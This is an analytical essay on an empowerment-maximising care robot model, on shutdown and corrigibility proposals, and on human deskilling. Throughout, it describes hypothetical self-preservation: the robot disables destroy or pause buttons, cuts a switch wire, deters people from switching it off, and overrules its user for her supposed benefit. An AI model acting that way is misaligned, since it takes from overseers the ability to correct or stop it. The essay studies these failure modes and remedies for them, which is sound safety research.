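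The robot assumes that she will pause it with probability p and destroy it with probability q at each step, if the buttons allow it. Once paused, it stays paused for another step with probability p, so p is also the share of time that it spends paused. For large x and y, Heitzig and Potham derive approximate limits. The robot prefers a working pause button to having both buttons disabled if

pγd < 1

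and prefers to enable the destroy button as well if

qγ(1 + d(1 − γp)) < 1 − γ

A plain sum of bits gives exactly the same limits. The pause button gives the person 1 bit at every step, but she loses the d bits that depend on the robot at each step when it is paused. If d is 5, the gain and the loss balance when the robot is paused about a fifth of the time.

The limit for the destroy button has the same form as the upkeep condition. The chance of breakdown, Δ, becomes q, the chance that she presses the button, and the loss from upkeep, c, becomes the 1 bit she loses when the robot disables the button. At each step after destruction, she loses the robot's help, allowing for pauses, and the bit from the pause button. The robot therefore treats the chance that she decides to destroy it like the chance that a worn battery fails.

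Heitzig and Potham conclude that for most combinations of p, q and d, the robot will disable the destroy button. It will leave the pause button enabled unless p, q or d is too large. In their numerical run, with y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99, the robot enables only the pause button when p is below about 1/11 and q is not negligible. The approximate limit on p is close to this, at 1/9.9. For a person who rarely uses the pause button, the approximate limit on q is about 0.09%. If a step is an hour, the robot disables the destroy button once it expects her to press it within about 45 days on average.

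The woman in the wheelchair depends on her robot for only 1 bit of empowerment. The robot would therefore leave the pause button enabled however often she pressed it, because having the button makes up for the help she loses while the robot is paused. But it would disable the destroy button if it expected her to press it within about eight days.

Suppose a son switches his father's robot off for eight hours every night, so p is one third. By the approximate limit, the robot leaves the pause button enabled only if the father depends on the robot for less than about 3 bits. In the model, the father's dependence d is the same at every hour, even while he sleeps. A robot that accounted for his sleep would leave the button enabled at a much higher dependence.

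The value of q affects the pause button because the robot can also compare having both buttons with having neither. At d = 10 and p = 0.15, the pause button alone is not worth the pauses. But both buttons together add 2 bits, so the robot would enable both if q were below about 0.05% and neither if q were higher.

Lengthening the horizon from γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.999 hardly changes the pause limit, because the benefit of the button and the loss from pauses are both spread over the same steps. But it makes the destroy limit about ten times stricter. A robot needs a long horizon to have rare faults repaired, so the same change that makes it look after its worn parts also makes it less willing to let anybody destroy it.

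### A robot that is no use to anyone

This result doesn't require dependence. When d is zero, meaning the robot makes no difference to what the person can do in ordinary life, the destroy limit becomes qγ < 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, the robot disables the destroy button once q is above about 1%.

The robot does this because control over the robot itself counts as human power. Compared with having only the pause button, a working destroy button gives the person one extra bit until she presses it. After that, she is one bit worse off at every step, because she no longer has a robot to pause. At γ = 0.99, this loss adds up to 99 bits, so a chance of about one in 99 that she presses the button cancels the benefit. To preserve her ability to pause it, a useless robot would therefore stop her from destroying it.

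This changes the result for the obsolete robot whose dock blocks three of the woman's destinations. She still has 3 bits of power if the robot is removed, but if it stays, the pause button raises her power from about 2.3 bits to 3.3. By this measure the robot should stay in her hallway, although it only adds a button that she can turn on and off. She is unlikely to value that button more than the three destinations.

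The designer could leave the robot's own state out of the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham require every state of the world to belong to at least one goal, but the goals don't have to distinguish a paused robot from an active one. The useless robot would then have no reason to protect itself. But the pause button would no longer add a bit to the person's power, which is the 1 on the right-hand side of the pause limit, while every pause would still take d bits from her. A robot that anyone depended on would therefore disable both buttons, however rarely it expected her to use them.

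### A mismatch in the scoring

The appendix to the 2026 paper seems to use a different score from the main text. In the appendix, a state in which the person has y bits contributes −y^(−k). The main text's equations for present and long-term power give −2^(−ky) for one person. With k at 1, a step at 90 bits is about 11% worse than a step at 100 bits under the appendix's score, but 1,024 times worse under the main text's.

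In the 2025 version of their paper, Heitzig and Potham apply the exponent to the number of goals, which is 2^y when power is y bits. They may have kept this form of the score in the later appendix while using y for bits. Treating y and x as numbers of goals would not fix the calculation, because a button would then double the number of goals, not add 1 to it. With 100 goals when the robot is active and 90 when it is not, d would be about 0.15 bits, and the robot would never disable the pause button.

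Heitzig and Potham do not publish limits for the score in their main equations, but one can calculate them by using that score in the same model of the two buttons. The robot then leaves the pause button enabled if

p < (2^k − 1) / (γ(2^(kd) − 1))

Suppose k is 1, d is 5, and the penalty for a step with an active robot and no buttons is 1. A pause button doubles the person's options, which reduces the penalty to 0.5 while the robot is active. While it is paused, she has 32 times fewer options, so the penalty rises to 16. The average penalty stays below 1 only if the robot is paused for no more than about 3% of the time, compared with 20% under a plain sum of bits.

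The table compares the published approximation with the recalculated limits for k = 1 and γ = 0.99. The destroy limits assume that p is close to zero.

| Dependence | Pause limit, published | Pause limit, recalculated | Destroy limit, published | Destroy limit, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | none | none | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 bit | none | none | 0.5% | 0.17% |
| 2 bits | 51% | 34% | 0.34% | 0.07% |
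| 5 bits | 20% | 3.3% | 0.17% | 0.008% |
| 10 bits | 10% | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.0002% |

At 10 bits, people can pause the robot for more than two hours a day under the published limit, but only about nine hours a year under the recalculated one. The robot would also disable the destroy button unless it expected people to take more than about 46 years, on average, to press it.

The recalculated pause limit approaches the published one as k approaches zero. But in the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham recommend ξ ≥ 1 and η > 1, which would make k greater than 1. At k = 2 and d = 5, the recalculated limit is only about 0.3%.

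The recalculation supports the paper's conclusion about the destroy button. The paper's conclusion that the robot will usually allow people to pause it holds only when people depend little on the robot or pauses are very rare. When people depend on it heavily, a score designed to protect them from losing nearly all their options makes the robot resist even a short pause.

### Protecting people or overruling them

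Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot would sometimes refuse to let people destroy or even pause it. They say it is unclear whether this is undesirable, since the robot would refuse only when doing so increases human power by their measure.

On this view, the robot protects people from a real loss. The case is strongest when one person presses the destroy button and another suffers the consequences. Suppose a hospital visitor with 10 bits of power would gain 1 bit from having a working button, while a patient would fall from 1 bit to 0 if the visitor used it. With ξ and η at 1, the patient's loss at each step counts about a thousand times as much as the visitor's gain. Disabling the button is much like locking the hospital's fuse box. Some presses would also be accidental, for example if a toddler got hold of the controls.

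But Proposition 10 involves only one person, who both presses the button and loses the robot's help. She may want the robot gone because she dislikes having a machine in her bedroom, a reason that need not appear in any count of options. The robot does not weigh that reason, and overrules her about itself because she will have fewer options without it. Calvin's defence of the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" has the same problem, though there the machines act for humanity as a whole.

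The robot also learns nothing from her actions. In the model, p and q are fixed chances, and a press doesn't change the robot's estimate of d. But someone who tries to destroy a supposedly helpful robot often knows something it doesn't. Its gripper may have started to pinch her, or a neighbour may now open the door for her. Her attempt is then evidence that d is lower than the robot believes.

In Heitzig and Potham's example of an irreversible command, the robot is more accommodating. If the person makes mistakes 10% of the time, the robot asks her to confirm the command once and then obeys. The robot with the two buttons cannot ask. The confirming robot also has γ set to zero, so it gives no weight to the power she will have after it obeys. A robot that looked far ahead might not obey as readily.

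The protective reading therefore depends on whether the robot estimates d correctly. Suppose the woman would lose only 1 bit without the robot, but it estimates her loss at 5 bits. It would then accept being paused only about 3% of the time, although with the correct value it would let her pause it as often as she liked. If she paused it for an hour every day, or about 4% of the time, it would disable the button. It would then have fewer chances to see how she manages without it and discover its mistake.

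## Would the robot make people more dependent on it?

The more people depend on the robot, the less it tolerates being paused or destroyed, and its behaviour can change how much they depend on it. After the robot has cooked a man's dinners for five years, he may have forgotten how to cook, and the meal service he used before may have closed. In that case, his power without the robot, x, has fallen, although the robot never tried to lower it.

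If y and everyone's behaviour stay the same, lowering x reduces the robot's total score because it makes every hour without the robot worse. If the robot expects no such hours, the score stays the same. A robot without a self-term therefore gains nothing directly from making people helpless. Dependence can still grow through neglect, because x has little effect on the score of a robot that expects never to fail. It can also grow as a by-product, if the robot's help erodes people's skills or gives the robot more power than it gives them, or through deterrence, if people who need the robot press its off switch less often.

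### Doing the work or teaching it

Suppose a robot can either do a man's cooking, repairs and paperwork or teach him to do most of this work himself. If it does the work, he has 10 bits of power while it runs and 2 bits after it breaks down. If it teaches him, he has 9 bits while it runs, because lessons take time, and 7 bits after it breaks down. His dependence is 8 bits in the first case and 2 in the second. Assume for now that he learns at once but needs continuing lessons to stay in practice, so the robot can't teach him for a month and then take over the work.

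A robot that expects never to fail compares only the 10 bits per step from doing the work with the 9 from teaching. At γ = 0.99, over an endless future, doing the work is worth 1,000 bit-steps and teaching is worth 900, where a bit-step is one bit for one step at full weight. The robot therefore does the work, even if a breakdown would leave him with nothing. Heitzig and Potham's proof about the two buttons has the same gap, because the robot's long-run score contains y but not x when it keeps both buttons disabled.

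Now let the robot assume a chance δ of permanent failure at each step. The long-run value becomes

x/(1 − γ) + d/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

The first part is what the man would have if the robot were already gone, and the second is what its survival adds. Compared with doing the work, teaching leaves him with 1 bit less in every step before the failure and 5 bits more in every step after it. The steps after the failure have γδ/(1 − γ) times the weight of the steps before it. Teaching is therefore better when 5γδ/(1 − γ) > 1, which at γ = 0.99 means a δ above about 0.2%.

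If a step is an hour, a robot with that failure rate lasts three weeks on average. Any decent robot lasts longer, so if it estimated its own reliability accurately, it would do the work rather than teach. With a longer horizon, at γ = 0.999, it would teach if it expected to last less than about seven months. Heitzig and Potham's score has a larger effect because it heavily penalises the drop to 2 bits. With k = 1 and γ back at 0.99, the threshold failure rate falls to about 0.004%, or an expected life of nearly three years.

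Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, found a similar pattern in a model of a firm whose AI outperforms its workers but sometimes fails. Keeping workers involved lowers output now but preserves their skill for when the AI fails. If workers cannot change employer, the firm invests less in their skill as future failures become rarer. The AI's performance when it works does not affect this investment, because the firm needs the workers' skill only when the AI is off. The robot also values unaided skill as a fallback, though it maximises human power rather than profit.

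In the model, skill also becomes harder to preserve as the AI improves, because workers learn partly by stepping in when it fails. With the learning and erosion rates that Singh and colleagues use in one illustration, about 57% of the work must pass through a worker for them to keep their skill when the AI fails 45% of the time, and about 92% when it fails 5% of the time.

x would also matter if the man paused the robot regularly. If his pause button is out of the robot's reach, the robot should start teaching him once he pauses it for more than about four hours a day. If the robot can disable the button, it does that instead and keeps doing the work, which gives him 10 bits in every step. Teaching him and leaving the button working also gives him 10 bits, 9 plus 1 for the button, but fewer whenever he uses it.

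Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to teach people useful skills, though they call this an intuition, and they say that reducing dependence would need an extra adjustment. These statements are compatible because, without the adjustment, the robot teaches skills that raise y. For example, it might teach the man to give it clearer instructions, which would make him more powerful while the robot works but not after it breaks down.

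### Help that wears down skill

Neglect can occur even if the robot correctly predicts that people will lose skills. Dependence can also grow as a by-product that the robot doesn't predict, for example if its world model treats people's abilities as fixed. Having the robot assume a failure would then not help much, because its model would still include skills that people have lost.

Heitzig and Potham's "inadvertent power seeking" can also increase dependence without any loss of skill. Suppose the robot manages the man's heating, accounts and medical appointments with a system too complicated for him to follow. His power with the robot rises from 10 bits to 12, but his power without it stays at 2 because he couldn't run the system himself. His dependence therefore grows from 8 bits to 10. The score gives the robot no reason to choose a simpler system that he could run.

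The evidence is mixed on how much receiving help erodes a person's skill. Singh and colleagues summarise an experiment in which high-school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems but, once the tutor was gone, scored below classmates who had never used it. In another experiment, programmers who used AI to learn a new software library gained little speed and were worse at reading and debugging code unaided.

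In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, and some asked an AI for help. Later, without the AI, those who had asked solved 3.42 items correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker solvers may have asked more. Those who used the AI also did worse alone afterwards than their performance with it suggested. A robot that sees the man cook well with its help may therefore set x too high and underestimate his dependence. It makes the opposite mistake if it has seen only his first hour without it.

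The best-known field evidence comes from doctors. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced an AI that detects polyps during colonoscopy. When working without the AI, the endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before its introduction and 22.4% after. The comparison was not randomised and covered three months before and three months after, so a change in patients or season might explain the drop. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill.

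Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period of using a polyp-detection AI, over 5,013 colonoscopies. They found no deskilling. The experienced doctors detected a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. But the AI had not improved their detection while they used it, so they may never have relied on it. A drop of roughly five percentage points is also still within the statistical uncertainty.

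This research gives a designer reason to let x fall with disuse in the robot's world model, but none of it involved a household robot, so it doesn't justify assuming a particular rate. The rate may depend on when the help begins. In the mathematical model of *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), learners move towards skill or reliance depending on which side of a boundary they start on. If the same is true of physical skills, a robot that does everything for a stroke patient in the first weeks could reduce x more than one that arrives after the patient has relearned to dress.

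### Fewer presses of the off switch

Deterrence is the only one of these routes by which the robot could gain from people being able to do less on their own. Deterrence requires an off switch that the robot can't disable, a way for the robot to affect what people can do alone, and a model in which people who depend on the robot more are less likely to switch it off.

Suppose the man has 9 bits of power with the robot and 7 without it, and has a 1% chance of destroying it at each step. Leaving out the value of the button itself, his long-run power is about 801 bit-steps. If the robot let his power without it shrink to 2 bits and he stayed just as willing to destroy it, the total would drop to about 552. But if his reluctance to destroy it cut the chance to 0.1%, the total would rise to about 837. He would have less power at each step without the robot, but the total would rise because those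 steps would come later and less often.

This incentive can't arise in Heitzig and Potham's analysis of the two buttons, because the analysis fixes the chances that the robot is paused or destroyed. It would arise in a more realistic model, since people do consider what they would lose. Making the button tamper-proof doesn't remove the incentive, because influencing the person remains as a way for the robot to avoid destruction.

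People can also become locked into relying on a robot without the robot planning it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population in which people copy successful peers, gain skill by practising and lose it by relying on AI. A temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices, can leave the population relying on AI after the advantage has gone, because going back would mean working with eroded skills. Two populations with the same average skill and the same number of AI users can end up in opposite states, depending on who holds the remaining expertise. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that a free trial month for a care robot might have lasting effects on x.

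### Building failure into the model

Heitzig and Potham's remedy for too much dependence is to assume that the robot might become defunct, meaning that it would do nothing, either temporarily or for good. This assumption also weakened the case for upkeep. The designer adds it in a second model wrapped around the robot's learned world model, so years of reliable service would not reduce the assumed chance of becoming defunct.

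When this chance is at its lower limit, 1% in this example, the steps after a permanent failure carry about as much weight as the steps before it, so the robot gives up about one bit of present help for each bit it adds to the fallback. At 2%, the steps after the failure carry about twice as much weight as the steps before it. The robot would teach at either rate, since its threshold is only 0.2%.

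The assumption also changes how much the robot's survival is worth, which is the term d/(1 − γ(1 − δ)) in the formula above:

| What the robot does | Value of survival, no assumed failure | Value of survival, 2% chance of failure per step |
|---|---|---|
| The work itself | 800 bit-steps | 268 bit-steps |
| Teaching | 200 bit-steps | 67 bit-steps |

Without the assumption, the robot does the work and its survival is worth 800 bit-steps. With the assumption, its survival would be worth only 268 even if it kept doing the work, because it expects a shorter working life. But it prefers to teach instead, which reduces the man's dependence to a quarter and the value of survival to about 67. Together, the two effects cut the value of survival to about a twelfth, and what the robot would take from people to avoid being destroyed falls with it.

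### The price of pessimism

If the robot never fails, teaching leaves the man with 900 bit-steps instead of 1,000. Giving up those 100 bit-steps to guard against failure is reasonable if the robot is less reliable than its maker believes. At a true failure rate of 1%, he would have about 801 bit-steps with teaching and 602 without it.

The robot's neglect of its own upkeep is harder to defend. While the robot is teaching, the man depends on it for 2 bits, as in the earlier example, where a recharge took 2 bits and saved 3.96. If the robot assumes a failure rate of 2%, it values the same saving at only 1.33 bits, less than the 2 bits a recharge takes, so it carries on with a low battery. If the assumed failures never happen, he loses about 2 bits on balance each time the robot makes this choice.

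Pessimism can even discourage teaching if people take time to learn. Suppose the man's fallback stays at 2 bits until he has had 50 hours of lessons, then jumps to 7. The robot must now expect to survive the lessons but fail at some point afterwards. At γ = 0.99, it would teach only if it assumed a permanent failure rate between about 0.4% and 5.4%. At lower rates, the man is too unlikely to need the fallback, and at higher rates, the robot expects to break down before he has learned anything. If the lessons take 100 hours, the robot would not teach at any assumed rate.

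A longer planning horizon would fix this, but it would also make the robot less willing to be destroyed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes a similar problem in firms, Caosun and Aral's "augmentation trap", in which a worker ends up worse off over a lifetime than without AI. This can happen when the person deciding how much to use AI looks less far ahead than the worker, or when the firm ignores what the worker's skills are worth to the worker. A robot that plans a hundred hours ahead for someone who will live another thirty years has the first of these problems.

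The robot's upkeep would suffer less if it assumed that its failures were temporary rather than permanent. Suppose it expects to be out of action in a random 20% of future steps, but always to recover. In the version with instant learning, it would still teach, because 5 extra bits in a fifth of the steps outweigh 1 bit lost in the rest. It would also still recharge, because it would value the saving at about 3.2 bits, more than the 2 bits given up. Its survival would be worth 160 bit-steps, a fifth of the original 800, mainly because the man now depends on it less. That is still more than twice the 67 bit-steps under a 2% chance of permanent failure. A designer who mainly wants people to keep their skills should therefore have the robot assume temporary failures, although assuming permanent ones would further reduce the value it places on its survival.

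### Spares, repairs and practice

Other ways of lowering dependence don't require the robot to hold a false belief. A second robot that can take over at once brings d to zero for both, but a bad software update or a network outage could stop two identical robots on the same day, as with the faulty batch of batteries.

The defunct-robot assumption doesn't protect him if each robot assumes only its own failure. Each robot's model still includes the other robot, so x looks high, neither robot teaches him, and the shared outage leaves him with 2 bits. To protect him, each robot would have to assume that every robot of its design stops at once. Because identical robots can fail together, a robot of a different make or a neighbour with a key is a better reserve.

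Repairable designs shorten the time people spend without help, but they also give the robot less reason to teach people to manage without it. If a technician always has the robot working again after five hours, the man gains little from being taught. Ignoring discounting, the robot would teach him only if it broke down more than about once every 25 working hours. This is fine as long as the technician comes, but if the repair firm closes, the man depends on a machine that nobody can mend and has not learned to cope on his own.

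Practice raises x whatever happens to the robots. Singh and colleagues list ways institutions keep people in practice, such as settings without AI, a minimum number of unaided cases before someone gets access, and rules that make people commit to a judgement before they consult the AI. A household could reserve one morning a week for managing alone. The robot would have to accept helping less on those mornings, and without an assumed failure it might try to talk people out of them. Practice won't enable the woman in the wheelchair to open a heavy corridor door, so an automatic opener that works without the robot would improve her fallback more.

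What a person can do alone also depends on other people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need human work. Workers can strike, and governments that depend on their taxes have a reason to listen to them. If machines replace that work, people could lose this influence even if no machine seeks power. They might keep getting richer for a time (a rising y) while their influence shrinks (a falling x).

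Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over. If young people stop training as carers because they expect care robots, the woman will have fewer carers to fall back on even before she buys a robot. Her robot could not bring those carers back by teaching her everything it can. No single robot causes the shortage, so a robot that considers only the effects of its own actions would calculate that it makes almost no difference.

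This argument about how societies might change is not based on measurements. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. An interruption might give people time to rebuild their skills and institutions. But it could also be when they need x most, if the machines they rely on stop receiving parts and updates after the last carers have retired.

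## Can a robot guard against breakdown without resisting being switched off?

In the recharging example, a robot that adds 2 bits to a person's power would let her lose up to 3.96 bits to cut its risk of permanent failure by two percentage points. It would let her lose just as much to avert a 2% chance that her son switches it off for good, because she loses the same help either way. Most designers would want to keep the 3.96-bit limit for preventing breakdown but reduce it to zero for preventing the son from switching the robot off.

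To do this, the robot has to tell a breakdown from a shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests defining shutdown as receiving a specific signal to shut down. Anything else that stops the robot, such as a flat battery or a passing car, is a breakdown. This definition is easy to program, but it doesn't always match what people mean by shutdown. If the button jams and the son pulls out the battery instead, the robot receives no signal, so it treats this as a breakdown and has a reason to hold on to the battery. The designer would have to count removing the battery as a signal too.

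### Compensating the robot

When someone switches the robot off, Stuart Armstrong's proposal, known as utility indifference, adds to its score exactly what it would have gained by staying on, which is 198 bits in the recharging example. A 2% chance of shutdown then changes the expected score by 0.02 × (198 − 198), or zero, so the robot gives up nothing to prevent it. The robot gets no compensation for a dead battery, so it still accepts a loss of up to 3.96 bits to avoid a 2% chance of one.

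The compensation has to match the loss exactly. Suppose the designer fixes it at 198 bits. If the woman comes to depend on the robot for 3 bits, staying on is worth 297 bits, and the robot would give up 1.98 bits to avert a 2% chance of shutdown. If her dependence falls to 1 bit, the robot would give up the same amount to make shutdown two percentage points more likely. The robot can avoid both problems by recalculating the compensation from its current estimate of d. Errors in that estimate then cancel out, so a robot that overestimates its importance still does too much upkeep but does not resist shutdown.

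A compensated robot acts as if it were certain that nobody will shut it down. Thornley points out that it therefore has no incentive to preserve its ability to respond to a shutdown command. If a wire in the switch corrodes, the robot gains nothing by repairing it. But Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that when Soares and colleagues defined "corrigible" machines, meaning machines that let people correct them, in 2015, they included a tendency to repair broken safety measures.

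Counting human options could help. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, a working button adds one bit to the woman's power, so the robot has a reason to repair the wire, and the compensation removes its reason to avoid having a working switch. The compensation would also have to cover the bit she loses when she no longer has a robot to control. This combination looks promising, but it depends on a list of goals that distinguishes a running robot from a stopped one.

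Acting as if shutdown will never come also leads to wasted upkeep. Suppose the woman plans to retire the robot in five hours. A service that takes 2 bits from her would save her only about 0.19 bits, but the compensated robot still calculates a saving of 3.96 bits and gets serviced. The robot also has less reason to teach people to manage without it, since it ignores the hours after they switch it off.

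Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a related way to modify nearly any goal so that a system pursuing it accepts updates. The system predicts its reward as if it could prevent updates at no cost, then chooses each step to maximise that prediction, so actually blocking an update would add nothing. Hudson reports that this produced corrigible behaviour in gridworlds and, through prompts, in language models. A care robot designed this way could still have a reason to charge, because its predicted reward could fall when the battery ran low.

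### Ignoring when shutdown comes

A designer can train the robot to have no preference about how long it runs before shutdown, instead of compensating it. Thornley calls this "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly the robot's life up to the shutdown signal. The robot can prefer one ten-hour life to another, but it has no preference between any ten-hour life and any twenty-hour life, however good or bad either one is.

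Thornley compares this to a free ice cream whose flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. Someone with no preference among the flavours would not pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, a robot with no preference among lifespans should not give up anything to make one of them more likely. Resisting shutdown nearly always takes some time or energy that the robot could use for its goal, so it should not resist.

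The robot can still protect itself from damage. In one of Thornley's examples, a rubbish-collecting robot will receive its shutdown signal at the fifth step whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road now, it is equally likely to earn 4 points, one at each of four steps, or to be hit and earn nothing, so it averages 2 points. If it waits for a gap, it loses the first step but is certain to earn 3 points. Being hit doesn't count as a shutdown signal, so the time before shutdown is the same either way. The robot therefore compares the two options normally and waits.

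This robot can take the possibility of shutdown into account. It treats the chances of different lifespans as fixed, and the designer can choose them through training. A 1% chance of shutdown at each step would make recharging slightly less than worthwhile, just as a 1% risk of later failure would. As the formula stands, however, those chances would not change if the robot learned that the woman will retire it this evening.

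Ignoring the chance of shutdown can make a robot reckless. Thornley imagines a machine that can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. If it steals, it has a 99% chance of being shut down before the next step, when it would bring in another $100. The machine steals anyway, because for any given lifespan the user ends up a dollar richer. On average, the user gets $3 if the machine steals and $100 if it works honestly. A compensated robot has the same fault. A care robot of either kind might hold the lift for the woman all afternoon even if her landlord would almost certainly switch it off by evening. Thornley replies that people can at least shut such a machine down and retrain it, although the woman would have to manage without its help in the meantime.

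Thorstad objects to the loss of performance more generally. He discusses work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in gridworlds containing a button that postpones shutdown. In one grid, an ordinary agent can press the button to extend its life from two steps to five and collect both coins. An agent trained to be neutral chooses at random between the short life and the long one. The loss has no upper limit, because the longer life could contain any number of coins.

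For a care robot, this loss comes only from shutdowns, since the robot still protects itself against breakdown. Suppose the son is about to switch it off while his mother is in the courtyard and needs it to open the door. The neutral robot would not try to persuade him to wait. But if its score included her power after shutdown, it would still have a reason to bring her inside first, since being inside would help her whenever he pressed the button.

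In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues gave simple gridworld agents less reward for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time before shutdown. The agents learned to pursue their goals effectively and to vary how long they ran. They were not scored on human empowerment, however, and it is still unknown whether the method would work in a robot with a detailed model of a household.

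Even a neutral robot can obstruct shutdown by accident. Thornley's example is a machine that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only off button because that is the most convenient site. Similarly, a care robot could block a wall switch by parking at its dock. Installing several switches in different places would largely solve this, since the robot has no reason to block them all.

### What a press can reveal

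Neither compensation nor neutrality gives the robot a reason to consider why someone pressed the button. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) builds on the idea that a robot unsure of what people want can learn from someone pressing it. Thorstad explains that a request to shut down should make the machine consider a bad outcome more likely if it continues.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot estimates an 80% chance that it adds 2 bits to the woman's power each hour and a 20% chance that it takes away 4 bits, perhaps by getting in her way in places where it has no sensors. If it disables the switch and carries on, she gains 0.8 bits an hour on average. If it leaves the switch working and she presses it only when the robot does harm, she gains 1.6. If she makes the wrong choice a tenth of the time, she still gains 1.36. The robot should leave the decision to her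 as long as she is wrong less than a third of the time.

A flat battery gives the robot no information about what she wants, because a harmful robot's battery runs down as quickly as a helpful one's. The robot therefore has reason both to charge and to accept being switched off. It also has reason to repair the switch, which adds 0.8 bits an hour in this example.

The robot loses its reason to defer if it becomes certain that it is helping. It then expects her to gain 2 bits an hour if it ignores the switch, but only 1.8 if it obeys, because she sometimes presses the switch by mistake. Thorstad also cites Neth (2025), who disputes that such a robot is sure to accept being switched off.

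Heitzig and Potham's robot cannot reason this way because it has no beliefs about people's actual goals. But Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground, in which a robot starts with no knowledge of the woman's goals, updates its beliefs as she acts, and gives more weight to the goals she is more likely to have.

For example, the robot might start by estimating a 5% chance that she wants to be rid of it. If people who want this press the destroy button nine times out of ten when they can, and others press it by accident one time in a hundred, a press raises the estimate to about 83%. Blocking the button would then stop her from achieving the goal she most probably has. A flat battery would leave the estimate at 5%.

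This addition brings back a problem that Heitzig and Potham wanted to avoid. They leave out people's actual goals because goals change and are hard to identify from behaviour. The woman might be furious with the robot tonight and want it back tomorrow, when its destruction can't be undone.

Thorstad describes another way a request can matter, even if the robot learns nothing about the future from it. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a machine that cares about respecting people's wishes may prefer to stay on if nobody has objected, but prefer to shut down once asked. A score based only on options doesn't include this kind of respect, so the designer would have to add it.

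### A robot that might turn harmful

Heitzig and Potham also suggest making the robot's model of itself include a small chance, at each step, of becoming permanently "corrupted". Corruption reverses the sign of their long-term measure of human power, as if the robot had begun working against people. This assumption differs from their suggestion that the robot might become defunct and do nothing.

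A simplified version shows how this affects upkeep. Suppose a healthy robot adds d bits to a person's power and has a chance κ of turning harmful at each step. After that, it takes m bits from her at every step, compared with having no robot. On average, its survival leaves her worse off if

κ > (1 − γ)d / (γm)

When d and m are both 2 and γ is 0.99, the threshold is about 1% per step. If a step is an hour, the robot would have to expect to turn harmful within about four days on average. With a score like Heitzig and Potham's and k at 1, the threshold falls to about 0.25% per step, which lengthens that time to about 17 days.

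Above the threshold, the robot would have a reason to let its battery die. Below it, the assumption reduces upkeep and resistance to shutdown equally. At κ = 0.5%, the robot would give up only about 1.3 bits to avert a 2% risk of breakdown, and the same amount to avert a 2% chance of shutdown. It would no longer recharge, since that takes 2 bits.

An off switch that works even on a corrupted robot changes this result. If people notice the harm and switch the robot off after five hours, its expected long-run value rises from about 68 bits to 130. Avoiding the risk of breakdown is then worth about 2.6 bits, so the robot recharges. While healthy, it also has a strong reason to keep the switch working. But it would resist a press it believed was a mistake, because it assumes it can tell whether it is corrupted. If it couldn't tell, a press could be evidence of corruption, as in the off-switch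 game.

### Shorter horizons and softer choices

Another option is to keep the robot's goal unchanged and limit how far ahead it plans. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists short planning horizons among the ways to keep AI systems from forming complex and dangerous plans. The table applies this limit to the example of the woman in the wheelchair, who depends on her robot for 1 bit and rarely pauses it. Each step is an hour, and the figures are plain sums of bits. Charging and servicing each take 1 bit from her.

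| Discount factor γ | Saved by charging instead of a 24-hour outage | Saved by a service that averts a 2% risk of permanent failure | Robot disables the destroy button if it expects a press within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.3 bits | 0.18 bits | 18 hours |
| 0.97 | 16.8 bits | 0.65 bits | 65 hours |
| 0.99 | 21.2 bits | 1.98 bits | 8 days |

At γ = 0.9, the robot still charges every day but skips the service. A fixed maintenance schedule could make up for this, so a short horizon would preserve most upkeep and make the robot much more tolerant of a destroy button.

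That tolerance lasts only while the robot thinks a press is unlikely. If it sees the son walking over to press the button, the expected time until a press drops to minutes, and even the robot with the shortest horizon in the table would disable the button if it could do so in time. A short horizon also does little to make the robot accept pauses, because the pause limit hardly depends on γ.

Making the robot less strict about choosing the best action does not separate self-maintenance from resisting shutdown either. Heitzig and Potham recommend a soft rule because a robot that always maximises its score may exploit errors in its model or in the measure of power. But a robot following the soft rule would be as likely to skip a worthwhile recharge as to leave its off button working, if it had equally strong reasons to recharge and to disable the button. Suppose it held back 38% of the time,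 as in the example of skipped servicing. If it had a chance to cut the button's wire every hour, the probability that it would do so within three hours would be about 95%.

### Correction as the only goal

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes systems whose only goal is to help a designated person, the "principal", understand, guide and correct them. Such a system would preserve itself only because it is the principal's tool, and a shutdown command would immediately override its self-preservation.

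In one of their examples, which is close to a decision about upkeep, an agent notices that it uses more resources than it needs. It believes it can cut consumption to 80% without significant harm, but that 45% would make it too slow to be useful, and it asks the principal whether this is the right balance. A care robot designed in this way might warn the woman that its battery will run out by four o'clock and offer to go to the dock. It would stay if she told it to, whereas a robot scored only on her options would go anyway.

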